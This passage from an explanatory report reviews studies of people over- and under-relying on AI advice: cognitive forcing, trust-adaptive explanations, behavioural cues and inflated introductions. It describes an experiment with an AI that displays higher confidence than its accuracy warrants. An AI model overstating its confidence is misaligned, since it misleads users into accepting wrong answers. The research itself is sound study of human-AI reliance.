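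Encouraging people to question a chatbot had less effect in a smaller study by the same team. Sixteen people used ChatGPT to answer three questions each, then tried again with suggested follow-up questions, such as why its answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, while their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that people have to think before they accept AI advice. They may have to commit to their own answer first, wait before deciding, or request the advice instead of seeing it automatically. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that such designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational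 Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found two other drawbacks, extra mental effort and a risk of under-reliance.

One response is to interrupt people only when they seem likely to make a mistake. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave people 30 problems in a row. Graduates answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, made a final decision and learned the correct answer. Then they rated their trust in the AI out of 10.

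These ratings predicted mistakes on the next problem. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore showed reasons for the AI's answer when trust was below 5, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8.

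In a test with a real language model and 30 people in each group, under-reliance at moments of low trust was 44% with this system and 65% without it. Over-reliance at moments of high trust was 42% with it and 56% without it. Accuracy across these moments was 68% with it and 58% without it, so people were not just accepting or rejecting more of the AI's answers regardless of whether they were right. These figures cover only problems on which the person and the AI at first disagreed.

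The timing of supporting explanations mattered, since doctors' accuracy fell when Srinivasan and Thomason showed them on every problem. A ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced over-reliance at moments of high trust. Showing a false "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds did not reduce under-reliance. The supporting explanations came with a 15-second wait, which may have contributed to their effect and would annoy many people in everyday use.

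A chatbot company would find this system hard to copy because it depends on people reporting their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of answers and outcomes instead, but no method worked well. Behaviour might provide better clues. Liu and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot's replies to 77 people and found that those who relied on it too much often copied and pasted whole sections, while those who relied on it less read the task carefully first. These are correlations, and nobody has shown that interrupting someone who copies a paragraph would help.

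Adapting an AI's behavior to users' trust also raises an ethical problem. The company would decide which users saw the case against an answer, and could use information about their trust to manipulate them. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users about the system. They also acknowledge that high trust may not be a problem when the AI is much better than the user at the task.

The comparison group in their experiments had also answered first, so the results do not show how much answering first helps. Most of the reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also had people answer first, so that researchers could count how often they changed their minds. Measuring over-reliance this way is itself a form of cognitive forcing. Ordinary chatbot users see the chatbot's answer before committing to their own, so they may accept more wrong answers than people do in these experiments.

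### After a misleading introduction

None of these studies of AI assistants gave people a misleading introduction and then tried to correct it. Kim and colleagues introduced Theta neutrally, as a prototype using technology similar to ChatGPT's. The doctors in Pakistan had learned to evaluate ChatGPT's output before they began. Ayre and colleagues' participants already had impressions of ChatGPT, some perhaps inflated, but the researchers did not control where those came from.

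Srinivasan and Thomason came closest to testing an inflated introduction when they studied an AI that overstated its confidence. It was right 64% of the time, while its displayed confidence probably averaged about 72%. Showing supporting explanations when trust was low helped most with this version, which had lost people's trust more often. Reasons for doubt did not help when they appeared on every problem, and when trust was high, people did worse with them than with no explanation. But participants learned the correct answer after each problem, so they could discover the exaggeration. A user who has read an inflated launch post usually doesn't get that feedback.

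Sources and pauses might still work after an inflated introduction, because users encounter them while deciding whether to rely on a particular answer. But sources help most when people open them, and in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who already trusted chatbots were less likely to look elsewhere. Expert framing could therefore make sources less effective for the people it had misled. A lesson might also fail to cancel out an inflated introduction, just as the safety information in the Cadillac study did not cancel out the enthusiastic pictures and tone around it.
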